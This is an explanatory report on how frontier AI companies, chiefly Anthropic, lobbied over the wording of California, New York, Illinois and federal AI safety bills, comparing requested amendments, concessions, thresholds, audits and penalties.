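# How AI Companies Negotiate the Text of AI Laws, and What Their Support for a Bill Means

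## The bills, the companies and how a bill becomes law

AI safety laws put duties on the companies that train the most capable general AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted one since 2025, and Congress is considering a national version. These companies are called *frontier developers*, and each law defines them by computing power, cost or revenue. Their lobbyists meet legislators, governors' staff and officials, propose wording, and offer to support the bill or threaten to oppose it depending on what it would require. Much of this happens in private. A *concession* is a change that a legislator makes to win an interested party's support or soften its opposition.

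This makes a company's support for a bill hard to interpret. Legislators may have persuaded the company to accept rules it would rather have avoided, or the company may have persuaded them to weaken the bill to rules it was going to follow anyway. Taken far enough, the second kind of persuasion becomes *regulatory capture*, the shaping of regulation to serve the regulated industry rather than the public.

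Knowing that Anthropic "supports AI regulation" would not have helped anyone predict both of its actions below, so the clauses of a bill matter more than that label. In July 2026 Anthropic sent representatives to the signing of Illinois SB 315, the only state law that makes frontier developers hire outside auditors every year. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had both supported the bill. In October Anthropic gave a confidential draft of a federal bill to a small number of congressional offices. *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the draft would override some state laws, including California's. Safety advocates called it weaker than the bipartisan bill already in the House. Anthropic's head of federal affairs responded that the company would update the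 override language and reconsider the risk thresholds.

### The main bills

| Bill | Outcome | Content |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Governor Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 | Safety plans, outside audits, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of mass harm |
| SB 53 (California) | Newsom signed it in September 2025; in force since 1 January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
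| RAISE Act (New York) | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025 and a rewritten version in March 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 72 hours, disclosure of ownership |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Governor Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026; takes effect 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties from 2028 | Much the same duties as California's, plus a yearly independent audit |
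| Massachusetts Senate proposal | Had not become law when Illinois acted in July 2026 | State safety rules for frontier developers |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925, US Congress) | Introduced 23 July 2026; no House floor vote by mid-September | National rules on audits, incident reports and risk assessment, overriding state rules |

The three states' laws already have effects well beyond their borders. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states hold about 40% of the US AI market, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the result a de facto national standard.

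The FRONTIER Act has little time left, because bills that Congress has not passed lapse when a new Congress convenes in January 2027. The bill was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Eight weeks later, none of the AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). If the FRONTIER Act lapses, its backers will have to start again in the new Congress. They would also face new committee chairs, because Democrats will control both chambers following the November elections (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026).

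### What the parties bargain over

A *coverage threshold* is the level of revenue, cost or computing power above which a law applies to a company. All three state laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and they put the heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. SB 1047 combined the same computing threshold with a training cost of over $100 million. Raising any of these thresholds can exempt a company from a law even if the rest of the text stays the same.

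A *safety framework* is a company's written plan for finding and limiting severe risks from its models. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a single incident counts as severe in Illinois if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or destroys or damages property worth over $1 billion. The model must also have contributed in one of a few ways, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

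The argument over frameworks is mostly about who sets the standard. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024), the June 2024 text of SB 1047 required a plan that gave "reasonable assurance" against an unreasonable risk of mass harm. A developer with a weak plan would have broken the law. The committee's staff (2025) noted that SB 53 set no particular standard for these plans and only required developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

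An *independent audit* is a check by an outside body on a company's models or on whether the company follows its safety framework. Illinois requires a check on compliance with the framework. Scott Wisor of the advocacy group Secure AI Project, who helped shape the bill, told Dougherty that a developer could do everything its framework promises, pass the audit, and still release something risky. Someone also has to decide who the auditors will be, and California began to do so in September 2026 with two laws, SB 813 and AB 1405. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes them as frameworks for certifying AI evaluators and registering AI auditors.

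Companies file *incident reports* to tell the state when something has gone wrong. California gives them 15 days, New York and Illinois give them 72 hours, and all three require a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The definition of a *critical safety incident*, the kind of event that a company must report, probably matters more than the deadline. SB 1047 counted events that demonstrably raised the risk of mass harm, including the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so companies would have had to report before anyone got hurt. In the July 2025 text of SB 53, unauthorised access to the weights still counted by itself, but loss of control over a model counted only if it caused death, injury or damage.

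*Whistleblower protection* stops a developer from silencing or punishing employees who report dangers or violations. California and Illinois have it. New York removed it, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. The FRONTIER Act gives whistleblowers no way to report violations, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*.

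*Penalties* are fines the state can collect, while *liability* means a company may have to pay for harm it has caused. SB 1047 allowed fines of up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labour, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model with $100 million in such costs, the maximums would be $10 million and $30 million, the same as those New York's legislature first wrote into the RAISE Act. The June 2024 text of SB 1047 also allowed courts to award damages to injured people. New York and Illinois now cap fines at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and California caps them at $1 million per violation. For a company with revenue above $500 million, a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of annual revenue.

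*Power to block a model* means the law itself, an official or a court can keep a dangerous model off the market. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of mass harm. California's and New York's current laws have no such ban. Anthropic's October draft would let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model, but only if the model posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of mass casualties or $1 billion in damage.

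*Preemption* means that a higher level of law overrides lower-level laws on the same matter. Its effect depends on whether Congress sets a *floor*, which lets states adopt stricter rules, or a *ceiling*, which forbids them to. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft preceding the FRONTIER Act would have preempted state laws for three years. A preemption clause can matter more to a company facing a growing number of state laws than all the other clauses combined.

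### The parties

Six companies appear often in this report. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT, and Google makes Gemini. Meta, which owns Facebook, trains its own models. Microsoft sells AI through its software and cloud services and is a large investor in OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok, is now called SpaceXAI.

Trade associations lobby for many companies at once. The California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group have all opposed or criticised at least one of the bills. Their positions may differ from those of the largest developers. In May 2026 TechNet's representative told an Illinois committee that audits without national standards would force private firms into "highly subjective determinations", while OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill that required them. A member company can also let an association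 attack a clause without publicly opposing the clause itself.

Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, fought SB 1047 and helped fund Leading the Future, a political committee that works against state AI rules. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the committee had raised more than $100 million by late 2025.

Advocacy groups are on the other side. Encode Justice (now Encode AI) and Economic Security California Action sponsored both SB 1047 and SB 53. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, and Secure AI Project co-sponsored SB 53. In California, a *sponsor* is an outside group that proposes a bill and helps draft it, and the legislator who carries the bill is its *author*. In Congress and in New York, "sponsor" means the legislator.

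### Where a text can change

A bill is easiest to influence during drafting, because nobody has yet voted for it. State Senator Scott Wiener authored both Californian bills, working from proposals by their sponsors. In Congress, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, did part of their drafting in public. On 4 June 2026 they released a draft to collect comments from "stakeholders, experts, and the public" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). They introduced the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later.

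The bill then goes to committees, first in one chamber and later in the other. In California, committee staff publish an analysis that lists supporters and opponents, members hear testimony, and the committee proposes amendments. The author usually accepts them, because the bill needs the committee's votes. Some amendments put more demands on companies. SB 53 passed the Senate 37–0 and reached the Assembly's privacy committee in July 2025. The committee's amendments added yearly outside audits from 2030 and a $100 million revenue threshold to spare smaller start-ups. The audit requirement was removed before the bill became law.

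Congress calls the equivalent session a *markup*. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a cosponsor of the FRONTIER Act, wanted a markup in September 2026. After an incident involving OpenAI and the model-hosting company Hugging Face, he hoped to add language on containing models.

In California, any bill that would cost the state more than a set amount goes to the *suspense file* of each chamber's Appropriations Committee. The committee later announces its decisions on hundreds of bills in one rapid session, without testimony. It can pass a bill, pass it with amendments, or kill it, all without giving a reason. The decisions are made in private beforehand, so a company that wants a clause removed without arguing for that in public has good reason to try at this stage.

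The full chamber votes next. Authors can still amend a bill at this point, and if the second chamber has changed the text, the first must vote again to accept it. California's constitution requires the final wording to be public for 72 hours beforehand, so last-minute deals have to close about three days before the vote.

The bill then goes to the governor, who in California can sign or veto an ordinary bill but cannot edit it. Governors therefore influence the wording by hinting at what they would sign. A veto can also shape the next bill. After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom convened a group of experts, and Wiener wrote SB 53 to carry out their recommendations.

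New York's governor has much more room to negotiate. By custom, the legislature holds a bill until the governor asks for it, which can delay the decision until New Year's Eve, according to MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. In the meantime, the governor can demand a *chapter amendment*, in which the two sides agree on changes, the governor signs the original bill, and the legislature passes the changes as a second bill. No law requires the legislature to pass the agreed changes, though no legislature has yet refused. Governor Hochul has used chapter amendments on roughly one bill in seven.

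Lobbying can continue after a bill is signed. The amended RAISE Act gives an office in New York's Department of Financial Services broad power to write further rules, which Cooley notes could include more reporting requirements.

### The positions a company can take

At any of these stages, a company or association can put its position on record, usually in a letter to the committee. It can support the bill, oppose it, or take one of two conditional positions. An organization that takes the position *support if amended* commits to supporting the bill once the bill's author makes specified changes, and one that takes the position *oppose unless amended* says which changes would lead it to drop its opposition. In July 2025, the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology trade groups took an *oppose unless amended* position on SB 53, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group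 and the Chamber of Progress opposed the bill outright.

A *neutral* company neither supports nor fights a bill. The bill's author may well give up a clause to keep a company neutral, since a governor finds it easier to sign a bill when no large employer is asking for a veto. An *endorsement* is a company's public statement that it supports a particular bill, meant for the press and the governor as much as for the committee.

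Each of these positions applies to one version of a bill. A company that endorses a bill in September may have opposed the June draft, and the only way to find out whether the bill changed or the company changed its position is to compare the two versions.

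## Support in exchange for amendments: California's SB 1047

In a "support if amended" letter, a company lists the changes it wants in exchange for supporting a bill. The bill's author decides which changes to make, and the company then decides whether to support the amended bill. SB 1047 is a good case for following all three steps because the company's letters and the versions of the bill from before and after the changes are public.

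The company was Anthropic, which wrote on 23 July 2024 to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, and copied in the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener (Anthropic, 2024). The bill could still be amended when the letter arrived. Plural Policy, which tracks state bills, records that the committee put SB 1047 on its suspense file on 7 August and passed it with amendments on 15 August, by 11 votes to 3.

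Anthropic promised to support the bill if Wiener made every change on its list. If he made only some of them, it "may or may not support the bill". These terms gave Wiener little reason to make only some of the changes, but many of them might also calm his other critics.

### Anthropic's case for punishing harm

Anthropic was responding to the 3 July version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That version still required safety frameworks to give "reasonable assurance" against *critical harm*. It defined critical harm as mass casualties from a weapon of mass destruction; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure or from a model acting with little supervision; or comparably grave harm. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would collect the frameworks and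 issue guidance on their contents. The attorney general could sue over any violation and seek a fine tied to the model's training cost, even if nobody had been hurt.

Anthropic called this "pre-harm enforcement" and wanted most of it removed. It argued mainly that nobody yet knew which precautions worked. Its own framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had taken its leaders months to write, and they still found many ambiguities when they first applied it to a product launch. In its view, a state agency that had never built a frontier model could easily pick the wrong rules, and companies would then spend their effort following them.

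Under Anthropic's alternative, developers would have to write and publish a framework but could decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act only if a developer had no framework, ignored its framework or lied about it, or if a catastrophe was imminent. If a poor framework materially contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if somebody else had misused the model.

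The liability clause placed heavy demands on developers. Anthropic justified them by contrasting AI models with laptops. Courts don't blame a laptop's manufacturer when a terrorist uses it to plan an attack, because the manufacturer has no realistic way to prevent that. An AI developer can train its model to refuse, so Anthropic argued that developers have a duty to look into catastrophic misuse and take reasonable steps against it. The company also thought this approach should appeal to honest sceptics, because a developer that considered the risks imaginary could skip the precautions and risk being held liable if it was wrong.

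There are two problems with this. Other people besides the developer are at risk, and the threat of a lawsuit stops growing once the damage exceeds what the company can pay. A developer with $20 billion in assets can lose at most $20 billion, whether the catastrophe costs $20 billion or $300 billion.

In August, Anthropic told the governor that serious misuse of AI might be only one to three years away, and that detailed rules might start to make sense in two or three years. If both estimates were right, the rules could easily have come after the misuse.

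### What Wiener accepted

Wiener's changes came out of committee on 15 August. Calvin went through them clause by clause in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors. Wiener amended the text again on 22 August, so the table below also draws on the final version that the Legislature sent to the governor.

| Anthropic's request | What Wiener did | Result |
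|---|---|---|
| Before any harm, let the state act only over a missing, ignored or misrepresented framework, or an imminent catastrophe | Limited the large fines to violations that cause harm or imminent danger, but let the attorney general seek court orders over any violation | Partly adopted |
| Make the quality of a framework count when a court decides whether the developer took reasonable care | Added this and three related factors, and replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout | Adopted |
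| Drop the Frontier Model Division and let the existing Government Operations Agency raise the coverage threshold | Dropped the division, but gave the agency safety guidance and binding rules for auditors as well as the threshold | Partly adopted |
| Drop the rule that developers and cloud companies must publish uniform prices | Dropped it | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on customers who buy enough computing power to train a frontier model | Kept them | Refused |
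| Protect whistleblowers only if they report false statements about the framework or breaches of it | Kept protection for reports of any unreasonable risk of critical harm | Refused |
| Remove perjury and other criminal penalties | Removed them | Adopted |
| Demand less precise and reproducible testing plans | Let developers record specific tests before release instead of before training, but still in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them | Partly adopted |
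| Remove wording that might block outside testing of a model not yet tested | Exempted "reasonable evaluation" from the duties that apply before use | Adopted |
| Exclude military and intelligence operations from "critical harm", and delete its catch-all category | Kept the catch-all, and exempted only products for which the rules conflict with a federal contract | Refused |
| Have developers publish a redacted framework instead of filing documents with the state | Required publication, plus a copy and yearly compliance statements for the attorney general | Partly adopted |
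| Take contractors out of the whistleblower rules | Let contractors rely on the developer's internal reporting process, but still banned them from retaliating | Partly adopted |
| Count a fine-tuned model (one given further training) as new only if the fine-tuning cost $10 million or 10% of the original model's cost, whichever is greater | Set a permanent minimum of $10 million | Partly adopted |
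| Replace court-ordered deletion of a model with secure storage | Stopped naming deletion and shutdown as remedies, but did not add secure storage | Partly adopted |
| Extend the deadline for incident reports from 72 hours to 15 days | Kept 72 hours | Refused |

Wiener accepted four of the fifteen requests in full and seven in part, and refused four. The count is only a rough guide, because some of these concessions were far larger than others.

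Removing the perjury clause did little to weaken the bill. Calvin notes that existing law on filing false documents with a public agency still applied. The removal also took away an argument from critics, who, according to the think tank Brookings, had claimed that developers could go to jail over mistakes in their safety documents. Uniform pricing had little to do with catastrophes.

Replacing "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" was a larger concession. "Reasonable care" means the care a reasonable person would take, and courts have applied that standard for centuries. "Reasonable assurance" has no such history but probably required more of developers. Brookings concluded that the net result was likely "less rigor in safety and more certainty in the legal environment".

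The amendments narrowed one enforcement power and broadened another. Under the July text, the attorney general could seek a fine for any violation, but a court could order a developer to change or shut down a model only if the model had already caused harm or posed an imminent risk. The final text required harm or imminent danger for fines and dropped that requirement for court orders. Calvin points out that California courts grant such orders only when a wrongful act threatens irreparable injury, so this power was still limited, but it gave the state a way to act early.

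Wiener conceded more than Anthropic had asked for on penalties for failing to publish a framework. Anthropic was willing to let the state penalise a company that published no framework or lied about the one it had. Under the final bill, a developer that published nothing could face a court order, but it could be fined based on its training costs only if harm or imminent danger followed.

Other changes made the bill stricter. The July text required yearly independent audits from 2028. The final text moved the start to 2026, made the state's rules for auditors binding, and required developers to publish redacted audit reports. Anthropic had not mentioned audits in its July letter.

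Of the requests Wiener refused, the one on whistleblowers is the hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's concern about catastrophe. It would have removed the bill's protection for an employee who believed a model could help cause mass casualties but couldn't point to a false statement or a breach of the framework. Anthropic said the existing wording could encourage spurious complaints that leaked trade secrets. It added that it did not mean to limit the protections already in California's Labor Code.

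A partly adopted request could also leave a large gap. Anthropic's rule set the fine-tuning threshold at 10% of the model's original training cost, while Wiener set it at $10 million. These thresholds are the same for a model that cost $100 million to train. For a $1 billion model, Anthropic's rule would have exempted anyone spending less than $100 million on fine-tuning, ten times Wiener's limit. Wiener also refused a 15-day deadline, which was included in SB 53 a year later.

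### Complaints from both directions

ITPro's *Big tech is flexing its muscle* reported that some industry experts thought the amendments, made under the direction of tech companies, had undermined the bill. People worried about catastrophic risk objected that Wiener had removed the part that prevented harm. The July text let the state penalise a company for an inadequate safety plan before its model had done any damage. *California A.I. Bill Is Amended; Vote Is Expected by End of August* reported that the amended bill would make companies liable only if their technology caused real harm or imminent danger.

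The objection is right about the fines, and they matter because the prospect of a large fine makes a company take dull compliance duties seriously. But the final bill still contained preventive rules. It banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it required audits, testing and the ability to shut a model down.

In the Los Angeles Times' *This controversial California AI bill was amended to quell Silicon Valley fears* (2024), Russell Wald of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI called the amendments "more about optics than substance". He said they would appease a couple of leading AI companies but do little for universities and open-source developers, who publish models for others to modify. Wiener said the amendments took Anthropic's concerns into account.

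### Anthropic's answer

On 21 August, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom about the amended bill (Anthropic, 2024). He described it as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He believed that its benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

The benefits he listed closely matched the core of the July proposal. Developers would have to adopt safety frameworks and be honest about them, at a time when some companies still had none and others were vague about theirs. The quality of a framework would affect a developer's liability, which would give companies a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk. He also thought companies like his own could likely bear the cost of compliance.

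Most of Amodei's remaining complaints were about clauses that Wiener had kept or moved. The Government Operations Agency had inherited some of the Frontier Model Division's powers, and Amodei worried that its guidance, its binding rules for auditors and the duty of reasonable care might together bring back the kind of enforcement he had objected to. The attorney general could still seek court orders before any harm occurred. The bill also kept the identity checks, the 72-hour deadline and the broad whistleblower rules. He thought the burdens would probably be manageable if officials used their powers judiciously. He also blamed the bill's backers for some of the opposition, because they had underrated the problem of unnecessary burdens "until very late in the process".

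Amodei's letter to Newsom set out the bill's pros and cons "in the hopes of helping to inform your decision", but never asked him to sign it. That was consistent with the July terms, under which a partial deal might or might not earn support. The letter included a sentence that Wiener could quote in the bill's favour, but it also listed reservations from the AI company friendliest to the bill.

### The opposition that the amendments did not move

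The larger companies were much less friendly. *California A.I. Bill Is Amended* names OpenAI, Meta and Google as the critics Wiener was trying to appease. The attempt failed, and Bloomberg Government's *Vetoed California AI Bill Renews Pressure for Congress to Act* (2024) describes fierce opposition from the technology industry, including OpenAI and Meta, up to the veto.

Meta never seemed to have a list of amendments in mind. The week before the committee vote, its state policy manager, Kevin McKinley, told the Los Angeles Times's editorial board that SB 1047 was "actually a really hard bill to red line and fix". He said the company, which lets other developers build on its Llama models, was particularly worried about open-source innovation. Meta declined to discuss the amendments after they were made.

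The trade associations explained more fully why concessions made no difference to them. NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024) acknowledged that the bill's supporters had adopted several amendments in good faith, but still asked for a veto because the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". Nothing in Anthropic's list or Wiener's amendments could have satisfied that objection, since regulating how companies develop models was the bill's purpose. NetChoice also signed a second veto request on 28 August, with the Chamber of Progress, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and others. Chamber of Progress' *Tech Coalition Urges Newsom to Veto AI Bill* (2024) counted former House Speaker Nancy Pelosi among the bill's opponents.

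Pelosi and several other members of Congress from California took a side, which is unusual for a state bill. Eight others, including Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, asked Newsom on 15 August to veto the bill if it passed. The committee approved the amendments that same day, but the amended text did not appear until four days later. Lofgren and Eshoo also wrote to the Speaker of the Assembly on 19 August (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024).

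The eight members objected to the bill's substance as well as its drafting, calling it "unreasonable to expect developers to completely control what end users do" (Roll Call, 2024). Anthropic had argued that developers could and should prevent catastrophic misuse, so its compromise kept the idea that the members rejected. Lofgren also wanted the federal government to handle the matter. Amodei agreed in his August letter that national security risks might in theory be best handled at the federal level, but he doubted that Congress would act in time.

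### The veto

The Assembly still approved the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate approved it by 30 to 9 the next day, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

His stated reason had little to do with the clauses that Anthropic and Wiener had negotiated. According to Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047*, he objected that a test based on computing power and training cost would miss smaller models used in risky settings and burden large ones used for harmless purposes. Anthropic had not asked Wiener to replace that test, and it wanted the bill to cover only expensive models.

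This was probably not the whole reason, since a year later Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold. Months of opposition from large employers and members of his own party probably mattered too, though nobody outside his office can say how much.

Wiener also had to negotiate without knowing the governor's terms. Anthropic had sent him its terms in a seven-page list, but Newsom's office told the Los Angeles Times in August that it did not typically comment on pending legislation and that Newsom would judge the bill on its merits if it reached him.

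### Amodei's account of December 2026

More than two years later, Amodei wrote about SB 1047 again in a long post on X answering a critic of Anthropic's record on regulation. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) carries the full post in Chinese translation. In the post, he describes a much larger negotiation than the two letters do.

He says Anthropic soon concluded that Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company supported it or stayed neutral, and that Anthropic was not yet large enough to count. It also concluded that all the large companies loathed SB 1047, far more than they usually dislike legislation. He is fairly sure that the original version never had a chance of becoming law.

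So he looked for a compromise. For several weeks he spent hours a day reading the bill, asking other companies what worried them, and studying how laws had worked in other industries. He sketched several alternative designs for the bill and discussed them with its author and his team. Anthropic's lawyers helped him turn one into a formal proposal, and he wrote most of the July letter, which Hank Dempsey, the company's state policy lead, signed.

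Anthropic then tried to persuade the rest of the industry to soften its opposition. Amodei thinks it nearly succeeded, but the other companies decided that even the amended bill was too strict. Anthropic would not offer further concessions, because it would not have considered a weaker bill worth supporting. Amodei sent the August letter, which he now describes as cautiously supportive, and phoned Newsom to repeat Anthropic's position. He also says that an investor made a mafia-style threat against him to make Anthropic oppose the bill outright.

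If this is right, the July letter was partly an attempt to work out what much larger companies would accept. The letter offers some evidence for this. Anthropic wrote that its changes could broaden support for the bill, and it asked Wiener to drop the identity checks on cloud customers, which would have meant extra work mainly for companies that rent out computing power. So an outsider could have been wrong to read every request as a statement of Anthropic's own interests.

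Amodei's claim that the industry almost came to support the bill is harder to accept. He was defending his company's record when he made it, and the public evidence is against it. McKinley thought the bill was very hard to fix, and NetChoice objected to its basic premise. Companies may well say one thing in private and let their trade associations say another in public, but here the account of what companies said in private comes from Amodei.

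He also blames AI safety advocates. He thinks they misjudged the politics, attacked Anthropic for seeking a compromise, and unintentionally helped build the coalition that fought AI laws in 2025 and 2026 by pushing such a strong bill in such a partisan way.

### Was it a good trade?

Wiener had to choose between a stronger bill and one that was more likely to become law. Suppose, for illustration, that the original bill would have been worth 10 as a law and had a 5% chance of becoming one, for an expected value of 0.5. If the amended bill was worth 6 and had a 30% chance, its expected value was 1.8, more than three times as much. With these numbers, Wiener should have made the concessions as long as they raised the bill's chances above about 8% (0.5 ÷ 6).

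Someone who thought fines before harm were nearly the whole point of the bill would not accept a value of 6 for the amended version. If the amended bill was worth 1, its expected value was 0.3, less than the original's 0.5, and Wiener should have kept the original. Amodei would not accept that the original had a 5% chance of becoming law. If its chance was 0.5%, its expected value was 0.05, and even an amended bill worth 1 was the better choice. So people who want equally strong regulation can disagree about this trade in good faith if they differ on what the removed clauses were worth or on what Newsom would have done with the original text.

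The veto meant the bill brought no benefit, but that alone doesn't make the concessions a mistake, since a bill with a 30% chance of becoming law fails 70% of the time. The original bill would most likely have failed too, so the public probably lost nothing because of the concessions.

The veto is weak evidence about whether the amendments helped. Suppose Wiener had thought it equally likely that they had raised the bill's chances of being signed to 30% and that they had left them at 5%. A veto would follow 70% of the time in the first case and 95% of the time in the second, so after seeing one, he should have lowered his confidence that the amendments had helped from 50% to about 42%. A single veto can't justify a much larger change.

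Amodei's account suggests a different problem with the arithmetic. If Newsom really was waiting for one large company to become neutral, concessions too small to win one over would have barely improved the bill's chances. A weakened bill worth 6 that still had a 5% chance of passing had an expected value of 0.3, less than the original's. Wiener would then have needed either to concede enough to make a large company neutral or to keep his stronger text. Amodei's account implies that the first option would have weakened the bill too much, because the other companies wanted more removed than Anthropic thought the bill could lose.

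## Amendments made just before passage: California's SB 53

The experts whom Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 released their final report on 17 June 2025. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the group. The group recommended "trust but verify", meaning developers should disclose how they manage severe risks and outsiders should check. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* pointed out that the experts mostly recommended the policies Newsom had vetoed, though they said little about legal liability.

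Wiener used the report to expand SB 53, which until then had covered whistleblower protections and a public computing cluster for researchers. In a July press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he called the bill "a work in progress" and promised to refine it with everyone concerned. PolicyRisk's *SB 53* lists the versions that followed, dated 8 July, 17 July, 2 September and 5 September. The 17 July version was stricter than the 8 July version, but the two September versions removed much of what had made it strict.

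### Two months of changes

The 8 July text required large developers to publish their safety frameworks and a report on each new model, and to tell the attorney general about critical safety incidents. It did not require outside audits, and the amount of the fines was still blank. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the 16 July hearing, compared developers that check themselves to students who grade their own exams.

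Wiener agreed to require yearly audits starting in 2030. The auditor would check whether the developer had substantially complied with its framework and whether any part of the framework was too unclear to determine compliance. The clarity check mattered because SB 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, and if a commitment is too vague, nobody can show that the developer broke it. Critics had warned that there were too few qualified auditors, so the committee gave the auditing industry four years to grow.

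The committee also changed the definition of a catastrophic risk, lowering the threshold from more than 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. A developer would also have to tell the state the first time one of its models crossed a danger threshold in the developer's own framework. The committee's $100 million revenue threshold was a figure Anthropic had used in its transparency proposal nine days earlier.

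The bill then went to the Appropriations Committee's suspense file. It came out on 29 August with a revenue threshold of $500 million and no audit requirement. The California Legislature's floor analysis of that version, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), shows that on 2 September the bill still protected contractors who blew the whistle and let the attorney general redefine which developers it covered. Wiener removed both clauses on 5 September, as part of a longer set of amendments on the Assembly floor.

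These amendments were large enough to send the bill back to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for another hearing on 11 September. In a new analysis, the committee's staff listed thirteen changes since July and said their purpose was "to address opposition concerns". The table covers the most important ones.

| Clause | 17 July text | 5 September text | When it changed |
|---|---|---|---|
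| Independent audits | Every year from 2030 | None | 29 August |
| Coverage threshold | More than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in revenue | More than 10²⁶ operations; full duties only above $500 million in revenue | 29 August for the $500 million; 5 September for the lighter duties below it |
| Maximum penalty | $10,000 to $1 million, depending on intent and danger; $10 million for repeating the worst kind of violation | $1 million for any violation, depending on severity | By 5 September |
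| Risk assessments of models used only inside the company | Developer publishes them, with redactions | Developer sends the state a confidential summary | By 5 September |
| Stolen model weights | Developer reports any unauthorised access, change or theft | Developer reports it only if it results in death or injury | 5 September |
| Whistleblower coverage | All employees and officers, plus contractors and advisers working on catastrophic risk | Only employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | 5 September |
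| Local rules | No override | State law overrides city and county rules on frontier models | By 5 September |

### What the changes do in practice

Without audits, the state depends on companies and their employees to find out whether a developer is following its framework. Transformer described the remaining approach as more "trust" than "verify". The audits would not have started until 2030, and a later Legislature could restore them before then.

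The new coverage threshold made the law weaker for some companies and stricter for others. Under the July text, a start-up with $300 million in revenue that trained a frontier model would have had the same duties as Google. Under the final text, it needs no safety framework and only has to report critical safety incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages and intended uses. A start-up with $50 million in revenue would have had no duties under the July text, but now has the same duties as the larger start-up.

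The maximum penalty fell tenfold only for a developer that knowingly endangered people more than once, though the San Francisco Public Press reported the overall change in penalties as a tenfold cut. The maximum stayed at $1 million for a first violation of that kind and rose for minor violations. Under the July text, a developer that unknowingly published a harmless document late risked a fine of at most $10,000 and had 30 days to fix its first such mistake. The September text has no such grace period and allows a fine of up to $1 million, though the amount has to reflect how serious the violation was. The trade associations complained about a $1 million fine for "a possible paperwork error".

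The newspaper also calculated that a $1 million fine for an event that kills or injures 50 people comes to $20,000 per life. This is misleading, because the fine punishes a developer for failing to publish, report or follow its framework rather than for the deaths, and the victims could still sue. Transformer suggested that published frameworks might help them by giving courts a record of what the industry considers reasonable care.

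Companies often use a model internally before they release it, and the committee's staff thought the most serious risks might appear during that time. The July text would have let any outside researcher read and criticise a developer's assessment of those risks. Now the developer sends a summary to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, and the public does not see it. Developers may be more candid in a confidential document, but only if someone at the office can judge the quality of the assessment.

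Removing the attorney general's power over definitions from the bill will matter more as training becomes more efficient, because a dangerous model may one day need fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Under the earlier text, the attorney general could have changed the definition by regulation from 2027. Under the final text, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the Legislature, so any update needs a new bill, which companies can also lobby against.

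The override of local rules had less immediate effect, but it bars San Francisco, where several of these companies have offices, from writing stricter rules for frontier models.

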